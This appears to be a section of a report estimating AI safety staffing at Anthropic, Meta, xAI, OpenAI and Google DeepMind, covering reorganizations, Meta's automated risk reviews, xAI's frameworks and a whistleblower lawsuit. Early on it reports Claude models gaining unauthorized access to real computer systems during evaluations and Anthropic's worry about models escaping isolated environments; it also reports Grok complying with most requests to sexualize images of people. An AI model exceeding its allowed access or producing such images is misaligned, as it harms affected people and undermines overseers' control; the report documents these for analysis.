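On 31 August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers from training models to safeguards and security. Its product teams had also stopped developing most new features. The effort began in early April, when the security team concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Each team had to meet set conditions before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer.

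The engineers cut the number of accounts with permanent access to models and customer data and set the company's computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. They also replaced old infrastructure and improved monitoring. If all 150 spent three months on this work, their time equaled a year's work by 37 or 38 people, close to the LessWrong estimate of Anthropic's entire technical safety staff.

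None of this raises the narrow count. Reliability engineers keep a service running, privacy engineers protect customers' data, and security staff are in neither count. The strongest candidates for an exception are the engineers who tightened the isolated environments in which models run, because Anthropic was worried about its own models breaking out as well as intruders breaking in. Someone who did this work permanently might belong in the narrow count. But Anthropic did not say how many of the 150 did it, and it had always intended to send them back.

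The researchers who moved to safeguards would have been included in the broad count while they were there. Anthropic did not say how many moved, so they can't be added to any total.

The transfer shows that Anthropic could delay its products to put many people on an urgent problem. Even with the extra staff, Anthropic later admitted, the effort had overlooked its evaluations, especially those run by outside organizations. In July it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during such tests, after someone had mistakenly left an internet connection open. The company had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it had only reviewed a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

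## Meta: the end of the Responsible AI team and automated risk reviews

Meta came to AI safety from social media, whereas Anthropic's founders set out to work on advanced AI. Until 2025, most of Meta's known safety staff checked whether its products treated people unfairly, invaded their privacy or harmed children.

### The Responsible AI team

*Building AI That Works Better for Everyone* (Kloumann and Tannen, 2021) described Responsible AI as an interdisciplinary team with a Fairness team inside it. Meta's system for housing advertisements is a good example of its kind of work. An advertiser chooses an audience, but the people who see the advertisement may differ from that audience in age, gender or race, because of their interests or competition from other advertisers. The system regularly compares the two groups, using totals instead of any one person's characteristics, and learns by trial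 and error how to change who sees the advertisement if the gap is too wide.

In 2022 Meta also assembled engineers, researchers and policy staff to deal with recommendation systems that pair two harmless topics in an offensive way. Meta's review of its Responsible AI work that year does not mention losing control of a model, a main concern of alignment teams elsewhere. The team's members therefore belonged, at most, in the broad count of safety staff.

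Meta began moving its Responsible AI team closer to its products before ChatGPT appeared. In 2022 it broke up the division that had managed all its AI teams, because Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, thought the arrangement made it hard to turn research into products. Responsible AI would report to Social Impact, a department that builds tools for non-profits, according to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*. Fortune (2023) reported the following March that the staff were working more closely with product design groups. Esteban Arcaute, the team's director, said that responsible AI "continues to be a priority at Meta".

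Less than eight months later, Meta disbanded the team. The company had laid off some members earlier in 2023, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* quoted Business Insider's description of what remained as a "shell of a team" with "little autonomy".

Most of the remaining members went to the Generative AI division, which Meta had set up that February to build products, and the others went to AI infrastructure (Newsio's *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* (2023)). The number of people moved is not public. A spokesperson told Reuters that Meta wanted the staff closer to the development of its core products. Another spokesperson, Jon Carvill, said the change would let the company "better scale to meet our future needs" and that the staff would keep supporting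 responsible AI work across Meta, according to The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure*.

This was the usual argument for integration, and Meta had used it when it closed Responsible Innovation in 2022. But the Responsible AI staff had supposedly been working closely with product groups for a year, so it is unclear what the second move added. Meta has reorganized its AI staff at least twice more since then, which makes it very hard to find out whether the former Responsible AI staff continued their old work.

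Kashyap Kompella, an industry analyst, told TechTarget that moving ethics staff closer to engineers made some sense, since each group could learn about the other's goals and constraints. He also thought a company needed a separate layer of people to oversee risk, legal matters and compliance. Meta still had such a layer in 2023 but started to automate much of that layer's work in 2025.

### What the automated reviews decide

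Meta's risk reviewers checked whether new features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content. No feature could go out to billions of users until the reviewers approved it.

Meta was legally required to do part of this work. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had supervised Meta's handling of personal data since 2012, and in 2019 Meta paid a $5 billion fine for violating its agreement with the agency. A new settlement required stricter privacy controls and an independent audit every two years until 2039, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*.

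In spring 2025 Meta began replacing most of the human reviews. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, reported from internal documents that the company planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. Under the new process:

1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases an AI system gives an "instant decision", which lists the areas of risk and the requirements the team must meet.
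3. The team checks that it has met those requirements.
4. The team launches the product.

People still review some projects, such as those that involve new risks or where the product team wants more feedback. But human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to ask for it.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. This could fit the 90 per cent figure if most updates are minor. But the documents showed that Meta was considering automated reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods.

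Zvika Krieger, who directed Responsible Innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. He accepted that automation could make reviews more efficient, but thought their quality would suffer if Meta automated too much.

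A former executive expected that launching products faster, with less opposition, would create higher risks. Another former employee called the plan almost "self-defeating", because outsiders scrutinise every new Meta product and regularly find problems the company should have taken more seriously. A current employee close to the reviews thought it "fairly irresponsible" to remove the people who imagine how things could go wrong. All three spoke anonymously. Katie Harbath, who had spent ten years in public policy at Facebook, was more favourable. She thought automated flags could reduce duplicated work and that a company needs more AI to be both fast and careful, but that people need to check the results.

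In June, Rob Sherman, who leads privacy compliance and AI policy at Meta, wrote that the tool identified the legal and policy requirements for a product and took no part in decisions about risk, according to CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees*. His description is hard to reconcile with an "instant decision". If he was right, the software looks up the rules and the product team judges its own compliance, so in a routine case no independent person considers the overall risk before launch.

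The audits are a weaker protection than the old reviews because they happen after decisions are made. An auditor who finds a bad decision can correct the system for next time, but the feature may already have reached users. Meta's headquarters in Ireland will continue to oversee product and data decisions for the European Union, so users there may have more protection.

### The job cuts of October 2025

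On 22 October 2025 Meta confirmed that it was cutting about 600 AI jobs. The cuts affected Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), its long-standing research laboratory, and the AI product and infrastructure teams (AP's *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025)). TBD Lab, which trains the company's large language models, had no cuts and kept hiring. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told staff that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision" (Fortune, 2025).

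Michel Protti, the chief compliance and privacy officer for products, announced separate cuts in the risk organization the same day but gave no number. The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025), citing the New York Times, put the number at more than 100, mostly people who reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* named the affected teams as Product Risk Program Manager, Shared Services, and Global Security & Privacy. Meta merged Global Security & Privacy with its regulatory readiness staff and the data protection officer's team.

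Only the second group of cuts clearly included people who checked for harm:

| Date | Change | People affected | Safety staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Responsible Innovation closed | About two dozen | Broad count at most |
| Early 2023 | Layoffs in Responsible AI | Not public | Broad count at most |
| November 2023 | Responsible AI split up | Not public, mostly reassigned | Broad count at most |
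| October 2025 | Cuts to FAIR, AI products and infrastructure | About 600 | None identified |
| October 2025 | Cuts to risk review | More than 100 | Integrity reviewers in the broad count, privacy reviewers doubtful |

The two October figures, 600 and 100, do not amount to 700 lost safety jobs. Some of the 600 may have worked on safety, but Meta did not identify any. Even the 100 are hard to classify, because checking that a product complies with a privacy order has little to do with the dangers of AI. Some of the 100 may also have moved to other jobs at Meta.

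Protti said that standard, automated processes were giving "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes" and that Meta needed fewer people as a result. Other reports suggested that executives were frustrated with the reviewers for slowing down products. Radical Compliance doubted that AI was the main cause, since Meta had hired too many people in the early 2020s and "automated" need not mean AI. But the documents from May had described an AI system that would make most of the reviewers' decisions, so AI probably contributed.

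### A framework and a new safety team

Meta created Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, after a poor reception for its Llama 4 model, according to Parameter. A month earlier, it had reorganized its AI teams, separating products from a unit called AGI Foundations (Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025)). The first clear evidence of a narrow-count safety team at Meta comes from Superintelligence Labs.

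Meta already had rules for its most dangerous models in its Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025. It added a section on loss of control only in April 2026, when it renamed the document. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the revision and a safety report on Muse Spark, the company's new language model.

Under the current rules, staff test a model before adding safeguards. The chief AI officer and a Director of Alignment and Risk then assign it a risk level, which determines the protections it needs. Staff test those protections and assess the remaining risk before anyone approves a release. One passage of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* allows either official to approve a model, but another requires the chief AI officer's approval. The director reports to the chief AI officer, who also runs the effort to build better models, so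 the person with the most reason to want a launch appears to make the final decision on its safety.

Meta also promised that the director would have enough people, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art risk mitigation and assessment". This is the closest it has come to a public commitment on safety staffing, but a breach would be hard to prove because Meta gave no number and did not say who decides what is enough. However, it also promised to describe the "time and resources spent" on its evaluations. If it gives specific figures in each report, outsiders could at least follow the trend.

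Meta is also developing a way for employees to report violations of the framework anonymously, and promises not to retaliate against anyone who does so in good faith. The reports will go to an internal governance group, the chief AI officer and the director, so the chief AI officer would be among those receiving a researcher's complaint that he had ignored a danger. The former OpenAI employees who wrote the 2024 "right to warn" letter wanted a route to regulators and independent experts for this reason.

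A "Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" within Superintelligence Labs signed the July 2026 evaluation of Muse Spark 1.1, along with an AI security team. In it, Meta (2026) reported that the model had reached the "high risk" threshold before safeguards, though not for loss of control, and that safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". OpenAI's Preparedness staff and Anthropic's Frontier Red Team do the same kind of dangerous-capability testing.

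It is less clear who leads the work. Summer Yue publicly presented the first Muse Spark report, according to PulseAugur, a site that summarizes AI news. Nathaniel Li was the contact for the July report. These roles don't establish who is Director of Alignment and Risk, or whether Meta hired that person from outside.

### What open models left for safety staff to do

Before 2026, Meta let anyone download its main Llama models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A developer who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Meta can't see what people ask that copy, close their accounts or take the model back. Safety staff therefore had to do most of their work before release, by filtering training data, testing the model and teaching it to refuse. They could also offer separate filters, but developers could leave them out. Safety staff had more control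 over Meta's own apps, where the company could watch how people used the model.

Open release also helped safety research, since outsiders could study a Llama model's internal workings without Meta's permission. Meta makes this argument in its framework. Counts of Meta's staff do not include this outside work.

Muse Spark was a closed model, and *Life After Llama* described its release as a turn away from the open strategy. Meta could now monitor all of the model's live traffic for unexpected problems, which gives safety staff work after every launch. The framework still permits open releases, but if Meta opens a previously closed model, its staff have to update the safety report because people can then do more with the model.

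Meta also trained Muse Spark on the reasons behind its safety rules, and hopes this will help the model handle situations the rules do not cover. The company wrote that the approach "doesn't replace human oversight; it elevates it", since staff still write the principles and test whether the model follows them. Meta did not say how many staff do this work.

### The delayed Muse launch

On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei called for slower AI development, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had delayed Muse by several months for safety testing and security reviews. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) described Muse as a model, while Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) called it the company's personal AI agent. Zuckerberg said Meta had not first asked its rivals to wait and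 had treated the delay as ordinary work.

He argued that every laboratory has commercial reasons to be careful, because people will not want agents that ignore their instructions and a company whose AI does harm will face legal and financial consequences. The first reason works best for harms that customers notice. It offers less protection against an agent that serves its user well by breaking into someone else's computer, although the threat of lawsuits might help there.

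Zuckerberg also said Meta was directing most of its computing power to serving people instead of racing to build AI that improves itself, and that it was working with outside experts and critics. He did not say how much computing power or how many employees Meta devoted to safety. The delay is some evidence that safety concerns can hold up a product at Meta, but it could also mean that the company had too few people to finish the checks on time.

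### What outsiders can count

The 2025 LessWrong census put Meta's superintelligence safety group at 5 full-time equivalents, when TBD Lab alone had several dozen researchers and engineers. A partial author list for the Muse Spark safety report, also on PulseAugur, has 14 names. The group may have grown, but author lists don't reliably show how many people work full-time on safety at either Meta or Google DeepMind.

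The broad count is even harder to estimate. Nobody outside Meta seems to know how many risk reviewers it had before October 2025, so the loss of 100 could be a small share of the staff or most of it. The plan to automate 90 per cent of reviews does not help with the estimate, because people will still do the difficult reviews, which probably take the longest.

Meta's total staff is the only figure that is easy to find. Meta had 75,945 employees in June 2025 (Shibu, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*) and about 78,000 just before another round of layoffs in May 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Using the census figure of 5, the narrow safety share in 2025 was less than 0.01 per cent. Most of those employees work on social networks and advertising, however, so a more useful share would divide Meta's alignment and testing staff by the number of people who build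 its AI models.

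## xAI: safety staffing at a company founded after ChatGPT

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and announced it that July, the same month that OpenAI announced Superalignment. He described xAI as a safer alternative to OpenAI, according to *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Claims Journal. Its main product is Grok, a chatbot that Musk wanted to be "maximally truth-seeking" and free of what he saw as his rivals' political bias. xAI had no existing safety team to reorganize or close, and it seems to have hired very few people for safety work in its first two and a half years.

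### Who was responsible for safety

The safety expert most closely linked to xAI was Dan Hendrycks, an outside adviser. In November 2023, Fortune (2023) listed him on the company's "advising team" and noted that he directed the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that had published the statement on extinction risk that May. He belongs in neither the narrow nor the broad count because he was an adviser who ran another organization.

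It is harder to tell which of the twelve founders was in charge of safety. In *X-odus*, Nolan (2026) described Jimmy Ba as the cofounder who "led research and safety efforts", but she wrote this the day after Ba announced his departure, and it is unclear when he took on the safety role. In early 2024, an engineer named Devin Kim asked Hendrycks and cofounder Guodong Zhang about safety before accepting a job at xAI, according to *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, 2026), which the law firm filed for Kim when he later sued the company.

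If Nolan's description is right, one founder was responsible both for making Grok more capable and for making it safe. OpenAI gave Mia Glaese a similar combination of duties in 2026, but she had several established safety teams under her.

### A team of two or three

Only one published report seems to give a headcount for xAI's safety staff. In early 2026, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in the Washington Post investigation *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that the AI safety team had "just two or three people for most of 2025". Its job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with Grok. The figure came from two unnamed people, and xAI did not respond to the reporters' detailed questions.

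The figure is close to a narrow count, and the little other evidence is consistent with it. The 2025 LessWrong census did not list xAI, and Arb Research found no safety publications from the company that year.

The only figure for 2023 and 2024 is Kim's statement that xAI had about 30 employees when he joined in April 2024. One full-time safety researcher would then have been about 3 per cent of the company. Kim says xAI later grew to "thousands of workers", many of them AI tutors who rate Grok's answers. A safety team of three would be 0.3 per cent of a company of 1,000 people.

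The broad count must have been higher, because xAI had other people in charge of product safety and Grok's behaviour. In March 2025 it also merged with the social network X, which had its own safety teams. Nobody has published a total for these groups.

### The frameworks and Grok 4

The team's small size matters more because xAI had promised work that required staff. The company never publicly joined the 2023 White House commitments, but at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included promises to disclose its models' capabilities and be open about their risks, as Fortune (2025) reported.

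| Date | xAI's promises and releases | What is known about safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | No figure (about 30 employees in total in April) |
| February 2025 | Draft risk framework | Probably two or three on the AI safety team |
| July 2025 | Grok 4, without a safety report | Probably two or three |
| August 2025 | Final framework and first model card | Probably two or three |
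| December 2025 | Image editing for everyone on X | Three senior safety leaders announce departures |
| June 2026 | Framework with yearly risk assessments | No figure, but xAI is hiring |

xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), the first draft of the company's rules for dangerous models, is dated 10 February 2025. It leaves the choice of tests and limits for malicious use to a later version. A copy dated 20 February contains the same passage.

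Musk announced Grok 4 on 9 July, before that later version existed. xAI released the model without a system card, the usual report on safety tests. The omission is hard to reconcile with the openness promised in Seoul, though it did not break the White House commitments, which xAI had not made. xAI may still have run some of the tests, and a team of two or three might not have had time to write them up, though xAI does not seem to have offered that explanation.

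The final Risk Management Framework followed on 20 August, with xAI's first model card at about the same time. In the framework, xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for releasing a model:

1. It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.
2. It must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

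*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, from AI Lab Watch, criticized the second condition most sharply, arguing that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. Even as a test of honesty, the limit is very loose, because a model that lied in 49 per cent of cases would pass. xAI said it planned to add thresholds based on other tests. AI Lab Watch also found the company's plans to prevent misuse disappointing, but thought them much less important.

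The biology and chemistry rules are more specific. xAI identified five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, such as acquiring a pathogen or getting around controls on equipment. It used automated filters to stop Grok from giving detailed help with any of them.

xAI relied heavily on outsiders for this work. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, helped write the restricted questions. Experts there and at three other bodies, including the research institute RAND and the US standards agency NIST, helped identify the five steps. Most of the other tests were public ones that anybody could run. This is a sensible way for a very small team to work, but someone inside the company still has to read the results and persuade managers to act on them.

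The company also relied on public scrutiny to find risks. It wrote that Grok's presence on X exposed the model to this scrutiny, and that xAI monitored conversations there and responded rapidly to risks. This approach can catch problems that no tester imagined, but only after users have seen them. It also does little for private conversations, as xAI acknowledged when discussing the limits of user reports.

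Under the framework, xAI designates "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks. A risk owner could be an engineer whose main job is to improve Grok, so xAI can assign responsibility without adding safety staff.

### Safeguards during the image scandal

In December 2025 xAI built Grok's image-editing tools into X, where anyone with an account could use them. Sexualized images of real people then spread much faster. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Regulators in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations.

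Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Two people also said that the X teams had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. X's filters offered little protection because they typically detected child abuse material by matching images against a database of known ones, which would not include an image that Grok had just altered.

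A small group of senior leaders oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour at xAI, and three of them announced their departures in early December. *When AI Safety Teams Quit*, a weak source from the little-known website Intelligibberish, names them as Vincent Stark, Norman Mu and Alex Chen and says none gave a reason. It describes Mu as leader of safety for post-training and reasoning. If he belonged to the team of two or three, his departure alone removed half or a third of it.

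The departures probably did not cause the scandal, which came only weeks later. Users had been asking Grok to undress people since the spring, and a person who worked on the image generator estimated that it complied about 90 per cent of the time. By that summer xAI had also relaxed its rules on staff labelling sexual material for training. A larger safety team might have objected more effectively, but X's teams did object, and managers went ahead.

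xAI tried to recruit more people for the AI safety team after the scandal. It also advertised for a manager to deal with law enforcement and for an engineer to build systems that detect abuse, spam and threats to child safety. The last two jobs belong in the broad count.

### The departures of early 2026

Tony Wu, who had led xAI's reasoning team, announced on 9 February 2026 that he was leaving, and Ba did the same the next day. By then six of the twelve founders had left, five of them within a year, and at least six other researchers had left in the previous few weeks. Every cofounder except Musk had left by the end of March, according to the blog of MindStudio, a software vendor, which cited a TechCrunch report.

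Musk attributed some of the exits to a restructuring that was intended to "improve speed of execution" and required parting with some people. Two former employees gave The Verge a different explanation. One said many staff were disillusioned by the focus on sexual content and the lack of safety standards. The other said, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company," and claimed that Musk saw safety measures as censorship and deliberately pushed to make Grok less restricted, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

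Taken literally, the second claim is wrong, because xAI had published a framework and a model card, and at least a few people had worked on safety in 2025. If it meant that those people had little influence, it fits with managers ignoring warnings before the image scandal. But the speakers were anonymous, and nobody outside The Verge can tell whether they worked on safety or only heard about it from colleagues.

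According to a repost of The Verge's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, the first source also complained that the company was stuck trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. He had left earlier that year and feared retaliation, which is a good reason to stay anonymous, but his anonymity makes his account harder to check. The merger with SpaceX had also given shareholders valuable new stock, and several of those leaving were starting businesses. Some would probably have left even if xAI had been very careful about safety.

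Ba's departure is especially hard to interpret. He thanked Musk and wrote that he would remain close "as a friend of the team". When safety leaders resigned from other companies, the safety staff had usually lost an advocate, but Kim's lawsuit describes Ba as the opposite of one.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court on 9 June 2026, alleging that Ba had fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns. He accuses the companies of unlawful retaliation and wrongful dismissal, and seeks unspecified damages. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. No court appears to have ruled on the claims, so what follows is Kim's account.

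Kim built the software that xAI used to collect training data and evaluate its models, and from December 2024 he led a group responsible for research tools. He was not on the safety team, so his dismissal would not have changed the narrow count, even if every allegation is true.

Kim says he began pressing for more safety staff and resources that December, after xAI released an image generator, and complained to Ba and Hendrycks. In January 2025 he warned that Grok could give usable instructions for bombs or biological weapons. In July he proposed stronger biological tests and training the model to refuse dangerous questions. xAI included both kinds of measure in its August framework, though not necessarily because Kim had proposed them.

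According to Kim, Ba replied to such concerns that "AI safety is useless" and had earlier said that "AI will kill us all anyway". Kim also alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid tests required in the European Union, until Musk intervened.

Kim and Hendrycks had meanwhile begun to study whether Grok was politically biased or treated racial groups differently. On 8 July, during this work, Grok praised Hitler in public posts on X. The company blamed faulty code, but Kim blames clumsy instructions that xAI had given Grok to counter a supposed bias. He says he had warned Ba about the model's real biases. Kim planned to present his work to the company's leaders in the week of 15 September, but Ba dismissed him on the 15th, making accusations that Kim says were false and that Ba partly withdrew during the meeting.

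Less than four weeks earlier, xAI had promised in its framework that employees could report breaches of its rules anonymously and would be protected from retaliation. Kim had complained openly and about a wider range of subjects, so the promise may not have covered him, though a court could still find that California's whistleblower law protected him.

The timing supports Kim's account, but the company may have had other, undisclosed reasons for dismissing him. Kim also has a financial interest in the case and a professional interest in its subject, since he became president of the Center for AI Safety shortly before he sued. Hendrycks, who could confirm or dispute much of Kim's account, directed the same organization when he began advising xAI.

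Kim says Musk expected proper safety testing and Ba defied him, while the anonymous former employee says Musk himself was weakening the safeguards. Both could be partly right, because Musk may have wanted tests for weapons and compliance with the law while also wanting looser rules on offensive or sexual content. If so, he could have supported some of a safety team's work and opposed other parts of it.

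### After the merger with SpaceX

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and by October the company was appearing in court as SpaceXAI (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In April 2026, Musk testified that OpenAI could not be safe because it sought a profit, though he acknowledged that xAI did too (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*).

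xAI's written commitments have grown since the merger. In the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) added large-scale manipulation to its list of main risks, promised to fully assess its frontier models at least once a year, and said it would release a model only after judging the risks acceptable. The framework's sections on weapons and loss of control no longer include the two numerical limits set in August 2025.

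The work has increased, for example on cyberattacks. In 2025 xAI thought it could rely on its basic policy of refusing criminal requests, because outside testers had found its models less capable than a human professional. By June 2026 it warned that frontier models could give attackers meaningful help, and it promised tests with AI agents, special training, filters and monitoring of deployed models. Two or three people could hardly do all this and also assess the other risks, so either the team has grown or xAI depends on staff in other departments and outside testers.

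xAI's hiring notices don't show whether its safety staff belong in the narrow or the broad count. The company says on its *Trust & Safety* page that it actively hires safety researchers, some of whom would presumably belong in the narrow count. Another advertisement from mid-2026, *Manager, Safety Operations*, is for a supervisor of staff who label data, handle appeals and enforce Grok's usage rules, which is broad-count work. xAI has not said how many of these posts it has filled.

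As at Meta, safety staff as a share of the company's whole workforce would now mean little, because SpaceX also employs people who build rockets and satellites. The company does not appear to have published how many people develop and run Grok.

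## Whether safety staff kept pace with company growth

The share of OpenAI's employees working on the risks of highly capable AI fell from about 4 per cent at the start of 2024 to about 1 per cent by the end of the year. The evidence for the other four companies is weaker. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team probably grew faster than the rest of the company in 2024, while the one Anthropic safety team with public headcounts grew more slowly than Anthropic did. Meta and xAI had only a handful of people in the narrow count in 2025.

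### Total staff

The best early company headcounts come from The Information, which reported in late 2023 that OpenAI had grown from 375 employees in February to 770. Anthropic had grown from 85 to 300 over the same year.

OpenAI's later employee totals are less certain. *OpenAI plans to scale upto 8,000 employees by 2026*, in the trade publication CIO&Leader, gives more than 1,500 for late 2024. A reader of the LessWrong census quoted about 3,000 for 2025. Fortune (2026) repeated a Financial Times report, based on two unnamed sources, that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year.

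Sources disagree on how many people Anthropic employed in 2026. *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (Olson, 2026) used that figure in February, although Observer had put the staff at roughly 2,300 at the end of 2025. Palazzolo's chart of the company's leaders, *Anthropic*, gave around 3,000 in May. *How many employees does Anthropic have?*, by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, gives 4,747 for June. Anthropic can't plausibly have hired more than 1,700 people in a few weeks. Steady growth from 2,300 to the 5,300 that its prospectus gives for September would put the staff between 3,500 and 4,000 in May and June, so the May figure was probably out of date and the June figure too high. Epoch AI warns that a newly reported staff count may be months old. For 2023, Revelio Labs' estimate of 617 is twice The Information's.

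Google DeepMind's headcount is hard to compare with those of OpenAI and Anthropic because Epoch AI counts only the main AI division at a company like Google. This leaves out many support staff whose counterparts at OpenAI are counted. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* put OpenAI and Anthropic "well behind" Google DeepMind in 2025, so if OpenAI had about 3,000 people then, Google DeepMind had more.

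Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI divisions in October 2025, so those divisions must have had more than 600 people beforehand.

The percentages in the table are safety shares. Blank cells mark missing figures.

| Company | Date | Total staff | Source of total | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Early 2023 | 375 | The Information | 7–30 (2–8%) | 45 (12%) |
| OpenAI | End of 2023 | 770 | The Information | 20–30 (2.6–3.9%) | 30–130 (4–17%) |
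| OpenAI | Late 2024 | More than 1,500 | CIO&Leader | 10–50 (0.7–3.3%) | 80–96 (5–6%) |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About 3,000 | Reader of the LessWrong census | 15 (0.5%) | |
| OpenAI | Spring 2026 | About 4,500 | Fortune | | About 200 (4.4%) |
| Google DeepMind | End of 2022 | | | 16–26 | |
| Google DeepMind | End of 2023 | | | 22–36 | |
| Google DeepMind | August 2024 | | | 30–50 | |
| Google DeepMind | 2025 | More than 3,000 | Inferred from Epoch AI | 30–50 (under 1.7%) | |
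| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | The Information | | |
| Anthropic | End of 2023 | 300 | The Information | | |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | | | 21–61 | |
| Anthropic | End of 2025 | 2,000–2,300 | Olson, Observer | 40 (1.7–2.0%) | |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | About 5,300 | Anthropic's prospectus | | |
| xAI | April 2024 | About 30 | Kim's lawsuit | | |
| xAI | 2025 | "Thousands" | Kim's lawsuit | 2–3 (0.15% or less) | 4 or more |
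| Meta's AI divisions | October 2025 | More than 600 | Job cuts | 5 (under 0.8%) | |

Some of the safety counts are from slightly different dates than the company totals. For example, the 30 and 45 in OpenAI's first row are Hilton's figures from August 2022, when the company had only about 290 people. They are 10 and 16 per cent of that total.

On these numbers, every company's narrow share was 2 per cent or less in 2025. Anthropic's was probably the highest and xAI's the lowest. The order of the other three is uncertain, because the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are only upper limits and OpenAI's is based on one person's guess.

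### OpenAI in 2024

Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI and that about 16 were left by August 2024. The original 30 would have been about 3.9 per cent of the company's 770 employees at the start of 2024. If nobody else left and OpenAI hired no replacements, the remaining 16 were at most about 1.1 per cent of its staff by late 2024, when it had at least 1,500 employees.

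Departures explain only about half of the fall:

16/30 × 770/1,500 ≈ 0.53 × 0.51 ≈ 0.27

The first fraction represents the loss of safety staff, and the second represents the growth of the company. Either alone would have roughly halved the share, and together they cut it to about a quarter of its earlier level. If OpenAI had replaced all 14 people who left, the share would still have fallen to 2 per cent. To keep it at 3.9 per cent, OpenAI would have needed about 58 AGI safety staff by the end of the year.

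Rounding in Kokotajlo's figures changes the percentages only slightly. A starting count of 28 to 32 people gives 3.6 to 4.2 per cent of staff, and a final count of 15 to 17 gives 1.0 to 1.1 per cent. His omission of new hires creates more uncertainty. The 2024 "Shallow review" estimated that 10 to 50 people were working on OpenAI's automated alignment research late that year. Even 50 would be 3.3 per cent of 1,500, less than the share Kokotajlo's count gives for the start of the year.

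The share might have risen if OpenAI had started the year with only the 20 or so people Leike reported in July 2023 and ended it with 50. OpenAI would have had to hire dozens of alignment researchers while its best-known ones were leaving, and nobody seems to have reported such hiring.

### Google DeepMind's growth of 39 and 37 per cent

Google DeepMind's AGI safety team grew by 39 per cent in 2023 and by 37 per cent in roughly the first eight months of 2024, which is equivalent to about 60 per cent over a full year. The team's share of Google DeepMind's total staff would have fallen over the whole period only if total staff had grown by more than 90 per cent.

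The LessWrong reader who gave a total for OpenAI also quoted a statement that DeepMind had more than tripled in size since 2021. Tripling in four years means growth of about 32 per cent a year. If Google DeepMind grew steadily at that rate, the team's share of its staff rose by about a fifth between the end of 2022 and August 2024.

Google DeepMind's total staff almost certainly did not grow steadily, because the merger with Google Brain in April 2023 added many people at once. If the merger doubled the staff, the safety share would have fallen by about 30 per cent in 2023 even though the safety team grew. This would have happened because existing Google employees moved into DeepMind, and Google as a whole would have had no fewer safety researchers per employee. The transfer of Google's responsible AI teams in April 2024 also increased DeepMind's total staff without adding to the narrow count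 of safety staff.

The 2024 figures are therefore the better test. The team kept pace that year unless the rest of Google DeepMind grew by more than 37 per cent in eight months, which seems unlikely without another merger.

### Anthropic's rapid growth

Between December 2023 and the end of 2025, Anthropic's staff grew about sevenfold. If that growth was steady, the company roughly doubled every nine months. Its Frontier Red Team grew by 27 to 45 per cent in the nine months to September 2025, so the team's share of the company's staff probably fell by about a third.

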